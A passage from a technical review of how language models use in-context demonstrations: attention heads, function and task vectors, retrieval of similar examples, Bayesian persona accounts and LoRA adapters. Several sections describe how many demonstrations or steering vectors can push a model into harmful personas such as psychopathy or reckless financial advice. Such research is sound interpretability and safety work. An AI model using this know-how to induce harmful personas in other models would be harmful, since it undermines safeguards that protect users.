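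*Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) divides the heads that matter for in-context learning into "writers", which support the right answer, and "cancellers", which suppress it. Writers gave 34–52% of their attention to the labels in the demonstrations (the answer part of each classification example), and cancellers gave 9–17 percentage points less. Even so, the content of the demonstrations and the query accounted for most of a canceller's effect in 20 of 27 cases. A head that attends heavily to the demonstrations can therefore either support or suppress the right answer.

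In *Mechanistic Fine-tuning for In-context Learning*, Cho, Luo and colleagues (2025) selected attention heads that concentrate on the demonstrations' labels, and trained the model to shift those heads' weight onto labels that were correct for the query. The training adjusted only $W_Q$ and $W_K$ and did not use the model's output. Average accuracy on eight classification datasets still rose from 66.6% to 80.2% for Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta. In tasks like these, which labels the model attends to clearly affects its answer.

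The same experiments showed a second kind of influence. In one test, none of the demonstrations had the right label for the query. The original model scored much lower with these demonstrations (13.5%) than with none (46.7%). After the attention training, it scored higher with them (68.7%) than with none (55.7%), although the label-copying heads were almost inactive. The demonstrations must have helped in some other way, but Cho and colleagues don't know how.

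### Which demonstrations get the attention

Han and colleagues, who proposed the kernel account of in-context learning, also looked for the kernel in a real model. Their main task for GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, was to label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. At the position where the model predicts the label, most attention went to the end of the query and the start of the prompt, but the labels in the demonstrations also received noticeable attention.

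For each of GPT-J's 448 heads, Han and colleagues took the highest attention weight within each demonstration and counted it as a vote for that demonstration's label. The best head's votes agreed with the model's own prediction 89.2% of the time, and a few other heads in the middle layers also did well. These figures somewhat overstate the evidence for the theory, because there are only two labels and picking the best of 448 heads inflates the agreement. When Han and colleagues used one head for all six of their tasks, instead of the best head for each, agreement on a second set of film reviews fell from 83.6% to 71.4%.

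They then asked what sort of similarity attracts attention. They ran the model on each text alone, recorded its probabilities for the next token, and defined the similarity of two texts as

$$\text{sim}(x_1, x_2) = \sum_o P(o \mid x_1)\,P(o \mid x_2)$$

where $o$ runs over all possible tokens. By this measure two texts are similar if the model would continue them in the same way, whatever they are about. The heads whose attention correlated most with this similarity were largely the heads that had reproduced the predictions. However, Han and colleagues admit that the correlations were "not high". They suggest that next-token probabilities lose much of the information that the heads compare, which is plausible, but a weak correlation is also what one would see if similarity were only a small part of what attracts attention.

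These heads don't measure general similarity of meaning. Han and colleagues also tried kernel regression with two ordinary sentence encoders, which turn sentences into vectors so that those with similar meanings end up close together. On the film reviews, the encoders scored 50.3% and 52.3%, about the same as guessing. The same method scored 78.9% with the internal features of GPT-J's best head. A sentence praising the acting and one condemning it are close in meaning for most purposes, but they need opposite labels.

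Using this result as evidence for relevance gating has another problem. The correlation compares demonstrations within one prompt, so it concerns how they divide their combined share of attention. It doesn't show how large that share is when every demonstration is off topic, which is the case that matters for financial advice and loneliness.

### Whose label the model follows

Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling In-Context Learning*, describe models as giving more "attention" to similar examples. But they measured which demonstration's label the model gave as its answer, so their results are about the examples' influence on the answer rather than attention itself.

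In one case, the query sentence called an actor's performance mesmerizing. One demonstration paraphrased it with few words in common, another used almost the same words but called the performance forgettable, and a third was a random sentence from the same dataset. Zhao and colleagues replaced the real labels with the letters "s", "l" and "b" so that the models couldn't work out the answer from the labels' meaning. They included each demonstration three times because, with single copies, the models tended to continue the sequence of labels (after "a", "b" and "c" they predicted "d").

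They ran twenty such sets for each of four datasets, on models from GPT-2 Medium to Llama 3 8B. The models chose the paraphrase's letter most often, the letter of the sentence with shared words somewhat less often, and the random sentence's letter much less often than either. This is good evidence that models can match a query to similar demonstrations, but it probably exaggerates how much they normally do so, since meaningless labels give them little else to use.

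A second experiment included the query itself, the most similar demonstration possible, among the demonstrations but gave it a wrong label. On tasks that the models recognized from the examples, such as naming the colour of a fruit, accuracy was lower than without any similar demonstration, though larger models more often gave the right answer anyway. On tasks that they didn't recognize, such as sorting messages by emotion, the models mostly copied the wrong label, and larger models did so more often.

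### Choosing the nearest examples

GPT-3, released in 2020, had room for only 2,048 tokens, so the choice of examples mattered a lot. In *What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) turned every available example into a vector with a sentence encoder and gave GPT-3 the ones nearest to the query. In a first test on 100 factual questions, GPT-3 got 46% right with the ten nearest examples and 31% with the ten farthest.

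They then compared nearest examples with random ones on several tasks. The table gives accuracy in percent, except for table descriptions, where it gives BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human-written text. The last column shows the result of reusing the nearest examples' answers without using GPT-3.

| Task | Random | Nearest (general encoder) | Nearest (encoder trained to compare sentences) | Reusing nearest answers |
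|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 88.0 | 92.0 | 90.2 | 50.2 |
| Table descriptions (ToTTo) | 28.4 | 40.3 | 38.1 | 14.1 |
| Natural Questions | 28.6 | 40.0 | 41.6 | 24.0 |
| Web Questions | 41.0 | 47.7 | 50.2 | 23.9 |
| TriviaQA | 59.2 | 57.5 | 62.4 | 26.2 |

The nearest examples gave better results in nine of the ten comparisons. The exception, TriviaQA with the general encoder, became a gain with the better encoder, so the result depends on how one measures nearness. On the film reviews, the neighbours' labels predicted the correct label no better than chance, yet GPT-3 did better with those neighbours than with random examples. Either the neighbours helped through something other than their labels, or some of the 4-point gain was luck (the score with random examples had a standard deviation of 2.7 points).

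For factual questions, much of the benefit came from facts in the retrieved examples. When GPT-3 was asked which city Zeus was the patron god of, it answered "Athens" after random examples. It gave the expected answer, "Olympia", after retrieved examples that included a question about the statue of Zeus at Olympia. A search program had found the useful fact before GPT-3 received the prompt. The result shows that relevant examples help, but not that GPT-3 ignored irrelevant ones. The comparison of the nearest and farthest examples didn't include a test with no examples, so the farthest ten may have helped, hurt or had no effect.

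Later work found smaller and less consistent gains. Zhang, Feng and Tan (2022), in *Active Example Selection for In-Context Learning*, trained a program to pick demonstrations. It improved GPT-2 by 5.8% on average and the smallest GPT-3 model slightly, but the benefit shrank on larger GPT-3 models. *Training-Free Long-Context Scaling of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that the examples most similar to the query gave the worst results on two question-answering datasets. On one of them, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 33.9 with the most similar example, 35.6 with a random one and 35.9 with the least similar. These differences are small. The proposed explanation is that the model tends to copy the answer from an example that looks very like the query, which fits the wrong-label experiment.

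The newest studies suggest that whether similar demonstrations help depends on the type of task. They still help with classifying texts. In *Seeing the Unseen* (2026), on detecting illicit promotions, retrieval by shared words and retrieval by meaning both beat random choice at almost every number of examples.

Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, found the same for Banking-77, a set of requests from bank customers with 77 possible labels. They then tested geometry, number theory and questions about detective stories, using up to 128 demonstrations with full reasoning. On average across five open models, the most similar examples did worse than both the least similar examples and examples chosen without selection. *Don't Take Things Out of Context* (2025) also found that similar examples had no reliable advantage on school maths problems, and did significantly worse in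 some settings.

Chung and colleagues blame the mismatch between how a problem looks and how it is solved. One of their queries gives a right-angled triangle and asks for a length along its longest side. The retrieval program picked another right-angled triangle problem, but its solution relied on 60-degree angles that the query didn't have. The model tended to reuse that solution's steps and got the wrong answer.

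They also tested how much models use the reasoning in demonstrations by replacing all the solutions with a copy of the first one, while keeping every geometry question and final answer. This made little difference with 16 demonstrations. With 128, Qwen3-14B fell from 73.1% to 70.6% and Qwen3-8B from 67.0% to 65.8%, so the models did draw on the individual solutions. But even with the copied solutions, going from 16 to 128 demonstrations gave Qwen3-14B about half of its usual improvement and Qwen3-8B nearly nine-tenths.

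Demonstrations with wrong answers can also be useful. Llama 3.1 8B solved 23.6% of the geometry problems when the prompt contained 16 correct solutions from the dataset, and 35.6% when it contained 16 of the model's own solutions, all with wrong answers. Chung and colleagues think a model can follow its own way of reasoning more easily.

### Hundreds and thousands of examples

Current models can take far more examples than GPT-3 could, and the advantage of choosing them carefully has mostly shrunk. *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues, 2024) compared random examples with ones retrieved by BM25, a search formula that ranks texts by the words they share with the query. On Banking-77, retrieval added 51.5 percentage points with one example and 4.9 points with 1,500. On TREC, where the task is to label questions by type, it added only 1.8 points with 2,000.

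This is partly because a single random demonstration shows the model only one of 77 labels, usually the wrong one, whereas 1,500 random demonstrations include about 19 with the right label. Bertsch and colleagues also added random examples to the retrieved set once they ran out of ones that shared words with the query, so the two kinds of prompt became more alike as they grew. Still, Qwen 2.5 7B's best score on Banking-77 was higher with retrieved examples (92.8%) than with random ones (88.6%).

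*Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models* (2024) extended the comparison to 18 datasets and found no significant gain from sophisticated selection over random selection. *Towards Compute-Optimal Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (Golchin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash with up to 200 examples. On a version of TREC with 50 labels, accuracy hardly changed after the first 50 examples when they were similar to the query, but was still rising at 200 when they were random. On three other datasets, on logical inference, maths and choosing software tools, random selection came close to similarity selection within 200 examples.

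Golchin and colleagues also built prompts from 20 demonstrations similar to the query and up to 180 others that stayed the same for every query. These prompts did as well as the best alternative or better. Apparently the first 20 or so similar examples provide most of the benefit of similarity, and adding many less similar ones does no harm.

The shrinking advantage of retrieval fits two explanations and doesn't distinguish between them. One is relevance gating. If attention selects the useful demonstrations, nobody has to select them beforehand, as long as the prompt contains enough of them. The other is that a large set of examples, however chosen, specifies the task and the possible answers.

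### Blocking attention between demonstrations

Bertsch and colleagues tried to test whether a model needs to combine all the examples into an overall picture before it reads the query, or mainly looks up relevant examples when the query arrives. They divided the examples into blocks and let each example attend only to its own block, the two blocks before it and the first block in the prompt. The query could still attend to everything. This restriction should hurt performance if the model needs the overall picture, but not if it mainly looks up examples.

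With a version of Llama 2 on Banking-77, blocks of 50 examples gave 95% of the accuracy of full attention. Bertsch and colleagues conclude that long prompts help mainly because the query has more examples to retrieve from. That is probably right for this task, but even with blocks of 50, an example could attend directly to as many as 199 others, and information could in principle travel further, from block to block through successive layers.

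When the blocks held fewer than ten examples, accuracy fell almost to zero, even though the query could still attend to every demonstration. So the model needed some attention between examples. Order also mattered, since grouping 1,169 demonstrations by label cut accuracy by 25.7 points on a dataset with 151 labels. Placing examples with different labels close together seems to help the model represent each one properly.

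This need may come from how the models were trained rather than from the task. Cai and Huang (2023), in *Scaling In-Context Demonstrations with Structured Attention*, removed attention between individual demonstrations and trained the model without it. The resulting model performed as well as or better than one with full attention. Bertsch and colleagues, by contrast, had imposed their restriction on models trained without it.

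None of this blocks the route from the demonstrations to the query, which is what relevance gating is about. A direct test would be to cut the attention links from the query and the answer to demonstrations on a distant subject, and check whether the answer changes. If relevance gating is correct, the answer should hardly change.

### Why accuracy says little about manner

The "random" and "least similar" demonstrations in these studies nearly always come from the same task as the query, so even a badly chosen one is relevant in most respects. A retrieval program scores a message about a lost card as very different from one about a failed transfer, but both customers are writing to the same kind of bank, in the same format, and want the same kind of reply. The financial advice and the question about loneliness are much further apart than anything in these tests.

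The scoring is also a problem, because with many possible labels a model can be accurate even if attention is bad at excluding irrelevant examples. Suppose a prompt has 1,500 demonstrations from Banking-77, spread evenly over the 77 labels, and one head chooses the label whose demonstrations get the most total attention. If demonstrations with the right label score 0.85 points higher than the others before the softmax, the right label gets 3% of the weight and each wrong label gets about 1.3%. The head picks the right label even though 97% of the weight is on demonstrations with wrong labels.

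Those wrong demonstrations do no damage because they are inconsistent with one another. If all 1,500 replies were also rude, they would be consistent in tone, and a head that carried tone as well as labels would pass on the rudeness at full strength along with the right label. The accuracy score would miss the rudeness because it measures only the label.

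## The case that examples set a task or character for every question

The main rival to relevance gating holds that language models use the examples in a prompt as evidence of what task the prompt sets, what sort of document it comes from, or who is speaking, and apply that conclusion to every later question. Similarly, someone who has read 1,500 rude replies from a bank can guess that the next reply will be rude without finding the earlier message most like the new customer's. On this view, a model shown sixteen pieces of reckless financial advice gives a reckless answer to a question about loneliness because the examples indicate that the speaker is a reckless adviser.

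Pretraining rewards this kind of inference because a model that identifies a document's author early will predict the rest better, including parts on other subjects.

### Demonstrations as evidence

Bayes' rule makes the idea precise. Let $c$ be a persona, meaning a character or set of traits, and let $c'$ be the alternative, such as an ordinary helpful assistant. After $N$ demonstrations $x_1, \dots, x_N$,

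$$\ln\frac{p(c\mid x)}{p(c'\mid x)} = \ln\frac{p(c)}{p(c')} + \sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln\frac{p(x_i\mid c)}{p(x_i\mid c')}$$

The left side is the posterior log-odds of the persona. On the right, the prior log-odds come first, followed by the evidence from each demonstration, which is positive if the persona makes that demonstration more likely. (Adding up the evidence like this assumes that the demonstrations are independent once the persona is fixed.)

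Suppose each demonstration gives one harmless fact about the same unnamed speaker, as in some experiments, and the prior log-odds that the speaker is a certain notorious figure are −3. Each fact is about 1.65 times as likely if the speaker is that figure, so it adds about 0.5 to the log-odds.

| Facts | Log-odds | Probability of the persona |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 4.7% |
| 2 | −2 | 11.9% |
| 4 | −1 | 26.9% |
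| 6 | 0 | 50.0% |
| 7 | 0.5 | 62.2% |
| 8 | 1 | 73.1% |
| 12 | 3 | 95.3% |

After six facts, the persona is as likely as not. Every fact adds the same amount of evidence, but the probability rises by only 7 points over the first two facts and by 46 points between the fourth and the eighth. If a model worked like this, the demonstrations would seem to have no effect at first, and then its behavior would change quite suddenly.

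The probability of an answer $y$ to a query $q$ is then

$$p(y\mid q,x) = p(y\mid q,c)\,p(c\mid x) + p(y\mid q,c')\,p(c'\mid x)$$

In this account, the query determines what each character would reply but doesn't affect how likely each character is. Under relevance gating, the examples have less influence as the query becomes less similar to them.

The formula leaves out the query, which is also evidence. An abrupt change of subject might suggest that a new document by a new author has begun, which would move the log-odds back towards the prior. So a Bayesian model could show something like relevance gating even if attention didn't cause it.

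The formula also leaves open how broad the persona is. Suppose an ordinary adviser has a prior probability of 96%, one who is reckless only about money has 3%, and one who is reckless about everything has 1%. Reckless financial examples soon rule out the ordinary adviser, but they fit the other two equally well, so the ratio between those two stays at three to one. The chance that the adviser is reckless about loneliness therefore never rises above 25%, however many financial examples the prompt contains. One reckless answer about gardening would raise that chance more than a hundred further answers about money. The rival view therefore predicts wide reach only if broad characters are common enough relative to narrow ones in the training text.

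### Vectors that carry a task

If a model draws a general conclusion from demonstrations, researchers might be able to find that conclusion inside the model and move it to another prompt. Two teams did this in 2023.

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, used prompts such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", where the right answer is "Yellow". They replaced "Corn" with a dummy query, "Plum", and copied the residual stream at the final arrow from an intermediate layer. This copy is the task vector. It can't contain the answer for corn, because corn wasn't in the prompt. They then ran the model on "Corn →" without the examples and overwrote the residual stream at the arrow, in the same layer, with the task vector.

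Across 18 tasks and several open models with up to 30 billion parameters, this kept about 80–90% of the accuracy of ordinary in-context learning. Without the vector or any demonstrations, the models reached only 10–20%. The second run contained no demonstrations, so no head could look up the one most relevant to corn. So for these tasks, most of the benefit of the demonstrations didn't depend on choosing among them after reading the query.

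In another test, Hendel and colleagues left demonstrations of one task in the prompt and inserted the vector for a different one. When the demonstrations put verbs into the past tense and the vector came from prompts that produced "-ing" forms, the model gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time. For two other pairs of tasks, it performed the vector's task 77% and 78% of the time. Some traces of the task were also readable in the vectors. When the researchers checked which output words a French-to-English translation vector would make most likely, "English" was among them, although the word never appeared in the prompt.

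Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, built a similar vector from individual attention heads. They ran many prompts for one task and averaged each head's output at the last token. Then they shuffled the answers among the demonstrations, so that the prompt no longer showed a consistent task, and replaced one head's output at a time with its average. They scored each head by how much this raised the probability of the right answer. In GPT-J, they added up the average outputs of the ten highest-scoring heads, out of 448, to get the function vector.

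Adding this vector to the residual stream about a third of the way through the model raised GPT-J's accuracy without demonstrations from 5.5% to 57.5%, averaged over six tasks. Llama 2 70B's accuracy rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures cover only queries that the models answered correctly when given ten demonstrations, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector can trigger.

The vector also worked in ordinary prose. GPT-J never produced a word's opposite when completing a sentence that began "When I think of [word]" and stopped after "I usually". With the function vector for opposites, it did so 61.1% of the time. The vector for translating into French sometimes led the model to translate the rest of the sentence as well. So a vector formed from a list of word pairs can affect text that doesn't resemble the list, though in each case the text still contained a word of the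 kind the task requires.

### Which heads the model depends on

Inserting a vector shows that the vector can cause a behaviour, but not that models normally rely on the heads that produce it. In the older explanation, in-context learning depended on induction heads, which match and copy earlier tokens. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with the heads that produce these vectors by disabling each kind in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They replaced each disabled head's output with its average and measured accuracy on 19 tasks with ten demonstrations each.

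Disabling function-vector heads did more damage than disabling induction heads. But the heads that score highest on one measure also tend to score well on the other, so Yin and Steinhardt disabled induction heads while sparing the top 2% of function-vector heads. In models with over a billion parameters, this did about as much damage as disabling random heads. Disabling function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still did a lot of damage, and the gap between the two tests grew with model size.

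Many function-vector heads started as induction heads. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Some heads lost their copying behaviour as the newer function developed, but no head changed in the other direction.

Induction heads still matter for predicting long passages of ordinary text, where later tokens are usually easier to predict than early ones. In models with more than 345 million parameters, this improvement depended more on induction heads than on function-vector heads, so neither kind of head explains every effect of a prompt. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found the same division in a standard model, a grown model that gained layers during training, and a looped model that reuses its layers. In all three, removing function-vector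 heads hurt few-shot accuracy more than removing induction heads did, but the grown and looped models relied more on induction heads than the standard one did. In those two models, induction heads eventually became the more important kind for tokens late in a text. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) also confirmed that function-vector heads contribute to tasks whose answers can't be copied from the prompt.

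The same head can have different effects on different queries. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* reports that removing the heads that suppressed right answers raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. But one group of heads suppressed right answers on a number-rule task and supported them on an opposites task. In one small model, the effects of the supporting and suppressing groups cancelled almost exactly, and removing both groups hardly changed the model's average preference for the right label.

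### What a distant question shares with the demonstrations

Attention is enough to explain all of this. Function-vector heads are attention heads, and Todd and colleagues found that at the last token of the prompt they attend mostly to the answers in the demonstrations. They could therefore attend to a demonstration's answer about savings accounts even when the new question is about loneliness.

An attention head that matches earlier answers, or earlier words from the same speaker, would match the financial demonstrations equally well whether the question was about pensions or loneliness, as would an induction head that matches the heading "Answer:". Relevance gating could therefore apply to every head in the model without limiting the demonstrations' influence to nearby topics.

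In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) examined how much question format matters to function-vector heads. They extracted function vectors for seven relations, such as opposites and plurals, from open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in another language, and multiple-choice questions. Vectors for the same relation were nearly perpendicular when one came from open-ended questions and the other from multiple-choice questions. Within one format, even vectors for different relations were very similar.

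This affected what the vectors did. In one test, Llama 3.1 70B completed "salty →" after a mixture of opposites and French translations. A vector for opposites extracted from open-ended English prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. The vector from French prompts made the beginnings of French words more likely instead, and the one from multiple-choice prompts raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points. Opiełka and colleagues also found heads that represented opposites in much the same way in every format. Vectors from those heads raised "sweet" by between 35 and 54 points, depending on the prompt format. Their effects were weaker overall, and they came from almost entirely different heads than the first vectors.

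*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) found much less dependence on format. With Llama 3.1 8B, a vector for opposites gave 73.8% accuracy in the template it came from and 74.4% in others. But these templates differed mainly in wording and style, which is probably a smaller change than going from an open-ended question to multiple choice.

In the financial example, the demonstrations and the question about loneliness are all open-ended requests for advice under the same headings, so these results give no reason to expect the format to limit the demonstrations' effect. If the same kind of vector carries both manner and these word tasks, changing the final question to multiple choice might weaken that effect more than changing its subject. That would be hard to explain if attention selected mainly by topic.

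### The belief-dynamics model

Word tasks are some way from character. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested the Bayesian account on personas directly. They proposed that demonstrations add evidence for a persona, while a steering vector changes its prior log-odds. They made the steering vector by averaging a model's activations over examples of a persona and subtracting the average over contrasting examples. If $m$ is the multiple of this vector added to the activations and $N$ is the number of demonstrations, the log-odds of the persona are

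$$\ln o = a\,m + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

Here $b$ is the prior log-odds, $a$ is the strength of the steering, and $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ determine how fast evidence builds up. If $\alpha$ is above zero, each new demonstration adds less than the one before. Setting the log-odds to zero gives the number of demonstrations at which the odds are even:

$$N^* = \left[-\frac{a\,m+b}{\gamma}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

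With $b = -3$, $\gamma = 0.5$, $\alpha = 0$ and no steering, this gives the six facts of the earlier example. Raising $\alpha$ to 0.5 increases the number to 36. Steering that adds one to the log-odds then reduces it to 16, so a small amount of steering can replace many demonstrations.

The main experiments used Llama 3.1 8B and five personas: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism, and the belief that life has no meaning. Each demonstration paired a question about whether the assistant would say a certain statement with the persona's answer, "Yes" or "No". The persona's answer was "Yes" for half the statements, so the model couldn't match the persona by repeating one answer. With up to 128 demonstrations, the probability of the persona's answer followed the predicted S-shaped curve, and steering shifted the curve to the left or right. Bigelow and colleagues fitted the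 four constants without the data from some steering strengths, then predicted the behaviour at those strengths. The predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's probabilities, averaged over the five personas, and the predicted crossover points correlated at 0.97 with the observed ones.

The equation fits very well, but it describes average behaviour rather than individual answers, and it covers only two alternatives at a time. In some models, including Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect. The equation's form is also weaker evidence for Bayesian inference than the fit suggests. When $n$ demonstration tokens have equal scores, the log-odds of the share of a head's attention that goes to the demonstrations rise with $\ln n$, which also gives an S-shaped curve. When $\alpha$ is close to 1, $N^{1-\alpha}$ is roughly a constant plus a multiple of $\ln N$, so the two curves can look alike.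 A model that only gave more attention to the demonstrations as their number grew might therefore fit some of the same data. The additive effect of steering is more specific to the Bayesian account.

For topical distance, the main limitation is that the final question always had the same yes-or-no form as the demonstrations and concerned the same persona. The equation has no term for the query, and the experiments did little to test whether it needs one. A useful extension would be to estimate $\gamma$ separately for near and distant questions. It should fall as distance grows under relevance gating, but stay about the same if the demonstrations establish a broad persona.

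### When models look up examples and when they infer a task

Models may look up relevant examples in some circumstances and infer a task in others. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, studied which of these mechanisms very small, two-layer transformers use. They trained the transformers to predict the next state in a sequence. Each training sequence came from one of $K$ Markov chains, random processes with ten states in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one.

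It could do this by finding earlier occurrences of the current state and checking what followed, which is the work of an induction head. Or it could identify which of the $K$ chains had produced the sequence and use that chain's probabilities, stored in its weights. For the second method, the transformers developed what Gibson and colleagues call a task recognition head. It averages information about all the neighbouring pairs of states so far:

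$$\varphi_n = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda(s_{i-1}, s_i), \qquad \hat{\pi}_n = \psi(s_n, \varphi_n)$$

The function $\lambda$ turns a pair of states into a vector, $\varphi_n$ is the resulting task vector, and $\psi$ combines it with the current state $s_n$ to give the prediction. When the researchers moved the task vector from one chain's sequence into another's, the transformer predicted using the first chain's probabilities.

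This head is a clear example of attention without relevance gating. It spreads its attention over the whole sequence rather than selecting states that match the current one, so the same summary is available whatever the current state is.

The number of chains in training determined which method the transformers used. With fewer than about 94, they learned to recognize the chains. Between about 94 and 7,000, they first learned to look up earlier states, then switched to recognition with enough further training. Above about 7,000, they seemed to keep looking up states, apparently because they couldn't store and retrieve so many chains. The lower threshold depended on which method the transformers learned faster. It roughly doubled when the researchers slowed the learning of lookup, and rose about tenfold when they gave the transformers the identity of each chain.

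If the chain is familiar, recognition needs a shorter sequence than lookup to predict equally well. Lookup also works on chains that the transformer has never seen. These thresholds are no guide to the size of any threshold in a large language model, but the trade-off probably applies more widely.

Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, found both kinds of behaviour within single models trained on tasks such as predicting the rolls of biased dice. For familiar tasks, the residual stream at position $t$ was approximately

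$$h_t \approx \mu_t + \sum_k \beta_{t,k}\,\theta_k + \nu_{s_t}$$

where $\mu_t$ is an overall average, $\theta_k$ is the vector for task $k$, and $\nu_{s_t}$ represents the current token. The weights $\beta_{t,k}$ were close to the Bayesian probabilities of the tasks. The task and the current token contribute separate terms that are simply added together, which is the rival view in geometric form. For unfamiliar tasks, the models used directions nearly perpendicular to all the task vectors, and these directions appeared only if training had included enough different tasks. Yan and colleagues also report that in the persona experiments designed by Bigelow and colleagues, the corresponding weights in a large language model tracked the accumulating evidence much as Bayesian probabilities would.

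Careless and hostile speakers are common in pretraining text, so a model could recognize one from a few examples and apply the same character to any subject. An arbitrary code, such as the letters Zhao and colleagues used to label film reviews, isn't familiar from pretraining, so the model has to look up similar examples. This would explain why similarity mattered so much in their experiments, without implying that examples of carelessness or hostility also affect only similar topics. But this explanation is an extrapolation from toy models, and nobody has measured which characters a large model has learned well enough to recognize.

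On purely numerical tasks, large models do something between copying and recognition. In *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*, Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3 models up to 49 points from an unknown function and asked for its value at a new input. The models' errors were well below what copying the nearest point's value would produce, and generally approached those of Gaussian-process regression, a statistical method, given the right kernel. So the models were combining examples or inferring a pattern rather than retrieving a single match. But the kernels that best fit their predictions were ones in which distant points are only weakly related, so the examples had mostly local influence in this setting.

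### Whether the task vector forms, and whether the model uses it

A defender of relevance gating can accept all these results and still doubt that they apply to the lonely person's question. In most of them, researchers extracted a vector from a prompt whose query suited the demonstrations. When the query is unrelated, the vector might never form. In the fruit example, the dummy query was a plum, which fits a task about the colours of fruit. When Hendel and colleagues blocked attention to the dummy query while extracting the vector, performance was poor. This suggests that the vector isn't always complete before the model reads a query, though it doesn't show that the query has to be on the same topic.

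*Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (Li, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence for this reply. The researchers took activations from different tokens in prompts for Gemma 3 models and inserted them into prompts without demonstrations. Activations from the colon just before an answer could make the model perform the task, but those from most other formatting tokens could not do so reliably. Yet a simple classifier could tell which of 14 tasks a prompt contained from tokens throughout it. In longer outputs, the influence of the inserted activations also faded from one independent subtask to the next. A question about loneliness after sixteen questions about money might count as a new subtask, but there would still be a colon before its answer, where the model could form the task representation as usual.

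Even if a function vector forms, it may have little or no effect. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) used function vectors to make Gemma 2 2B complete ABA and ABB patterns without demonstrations. Accuracy rose from 1% to 86% on ABA and from 11% to 89% on ABB. Disabling nine heads that retrieve the required item cut accuracy to 13% and 29%, respectively, although the vector was still present. An unrelated question might not activate the later heads that a task needs. This seems more likely for a task like completing patterns, which requires suitable material, than for a careless tone, which can affect any sentence.

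The prose experiments of Todd and colleagues come closest to testing whether a vector works in an unrelated setting, but the researchers inserted the vector themselves, and the query still contained a suitable word. The experiments show that a model can use a vector there, but they don't show that demonstrations would have produced it. The format experiments test whether a vector works after a change of layout, and the persona experiments test how a vector's influence grows with the number of examples, but neither varies the subject of the query much. The Markov-chain experiments show a model using one task vector with every possible current state, although all ten states are familiar parts of every task.

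To test this directly, researchers could put the financial demonstrations before the question about loneliness and record the activations at the heading where the answer begins. They would then replace those activations with ones from the same place after a question about pensions. If the advice became reckless only after the replacement, the vector had not formed on its own, as relevance gating predicts. If the advice stayed sensible after the replacement, the model couldn't use the vector on that question. If the advice was reckless from the start, removing the vector would show whether the vector caused it.

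## The case that weight changes act on every question

A model given demonstrations has to form the useful vector anew for each prompt, and it may fail to do so when the query is on a distant topic. Fine-tuning would avoid this problem if the changed weights added the same vector for every question. Experiments with a very common form of fine-tuning that takes little compute suggest that the changed weights sometimes do almost exactly that.

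### Adapters

Full fine-tuning adjusts all the numbers in a model's weight matrices. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves each original matrix $W$ alone and trains a small correction beside it, known as an adapter. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, write the output of an adapted layer as

$$h = \Big(W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA\Big)x$$

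The matrix $A$ reduces the input vector $x$ to $r$ numbers, and $B$ expands those numbers into an output vector. The rank $r$ is small, and $\alpha$ is a fixed scaling factor. For a square matrix of width 5,120, a rank-64 adapter has about 655,000 numbers to train instead of 26 million.

With rank 1, $B$ is a single column $b$, $A$ is a single row $a$, and the adapter adds $\alpha(a\cdot x)\,b$. This is always a multiple of $b$, and the input changes only the size and sign of that multiple. A one-vector prefix has much the same limitation, but it shares attention with the rest of the text and its weight can't exceed 1, while $a\cdot x$ has no such limit.

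A rank-64 adapter has 64 directions available, so it could learn to add one vector for questions about money and a quite different one, or none, for questions about naval history.

### The Trafalgar test

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, examined what such adapters learn. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model, on data that imply something without stating it. In one task, they trained the model to always pick the risky option in made-up scenarios, then tested whether it described itself as risk-seeking. In another, the data give distances and directions between real cities and a "City 12345", and the model has to identify that city. A third task uses the inputs and outputs of an unnamed Python function. On all three tasks, an adapter on one well-chosen layer did at least as well as adapters on every layer.

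They then ran the fine-tuned model on its first training example and on a description of the Battle of Trafalgar, and recorded the vector that the adapter added at each of the last 20 tokens of each text. This gave 40 vectors, or 780 pairs. The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Its absolute value was close to 1 for almost all the pairs. So the adapter had 64 directions available but used essentially the same one for both texts.

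To test whether this direction caused the behaviour, Wang and colleagues extracted it and added it to the original model as a fixed steering vector. On the Python task, adding it in early layers reproduced the generalization, though less reliably than the adapter did. Steering vectors trained from scratch matched or outperformed the adapters on all three tasks. Some of the extracted vectors could also be interpreted from the output words they promoted most. For a model trained to play safe, these words included "cautious" and "lowering", but also "clarinet", which has no obvious connection to the task.

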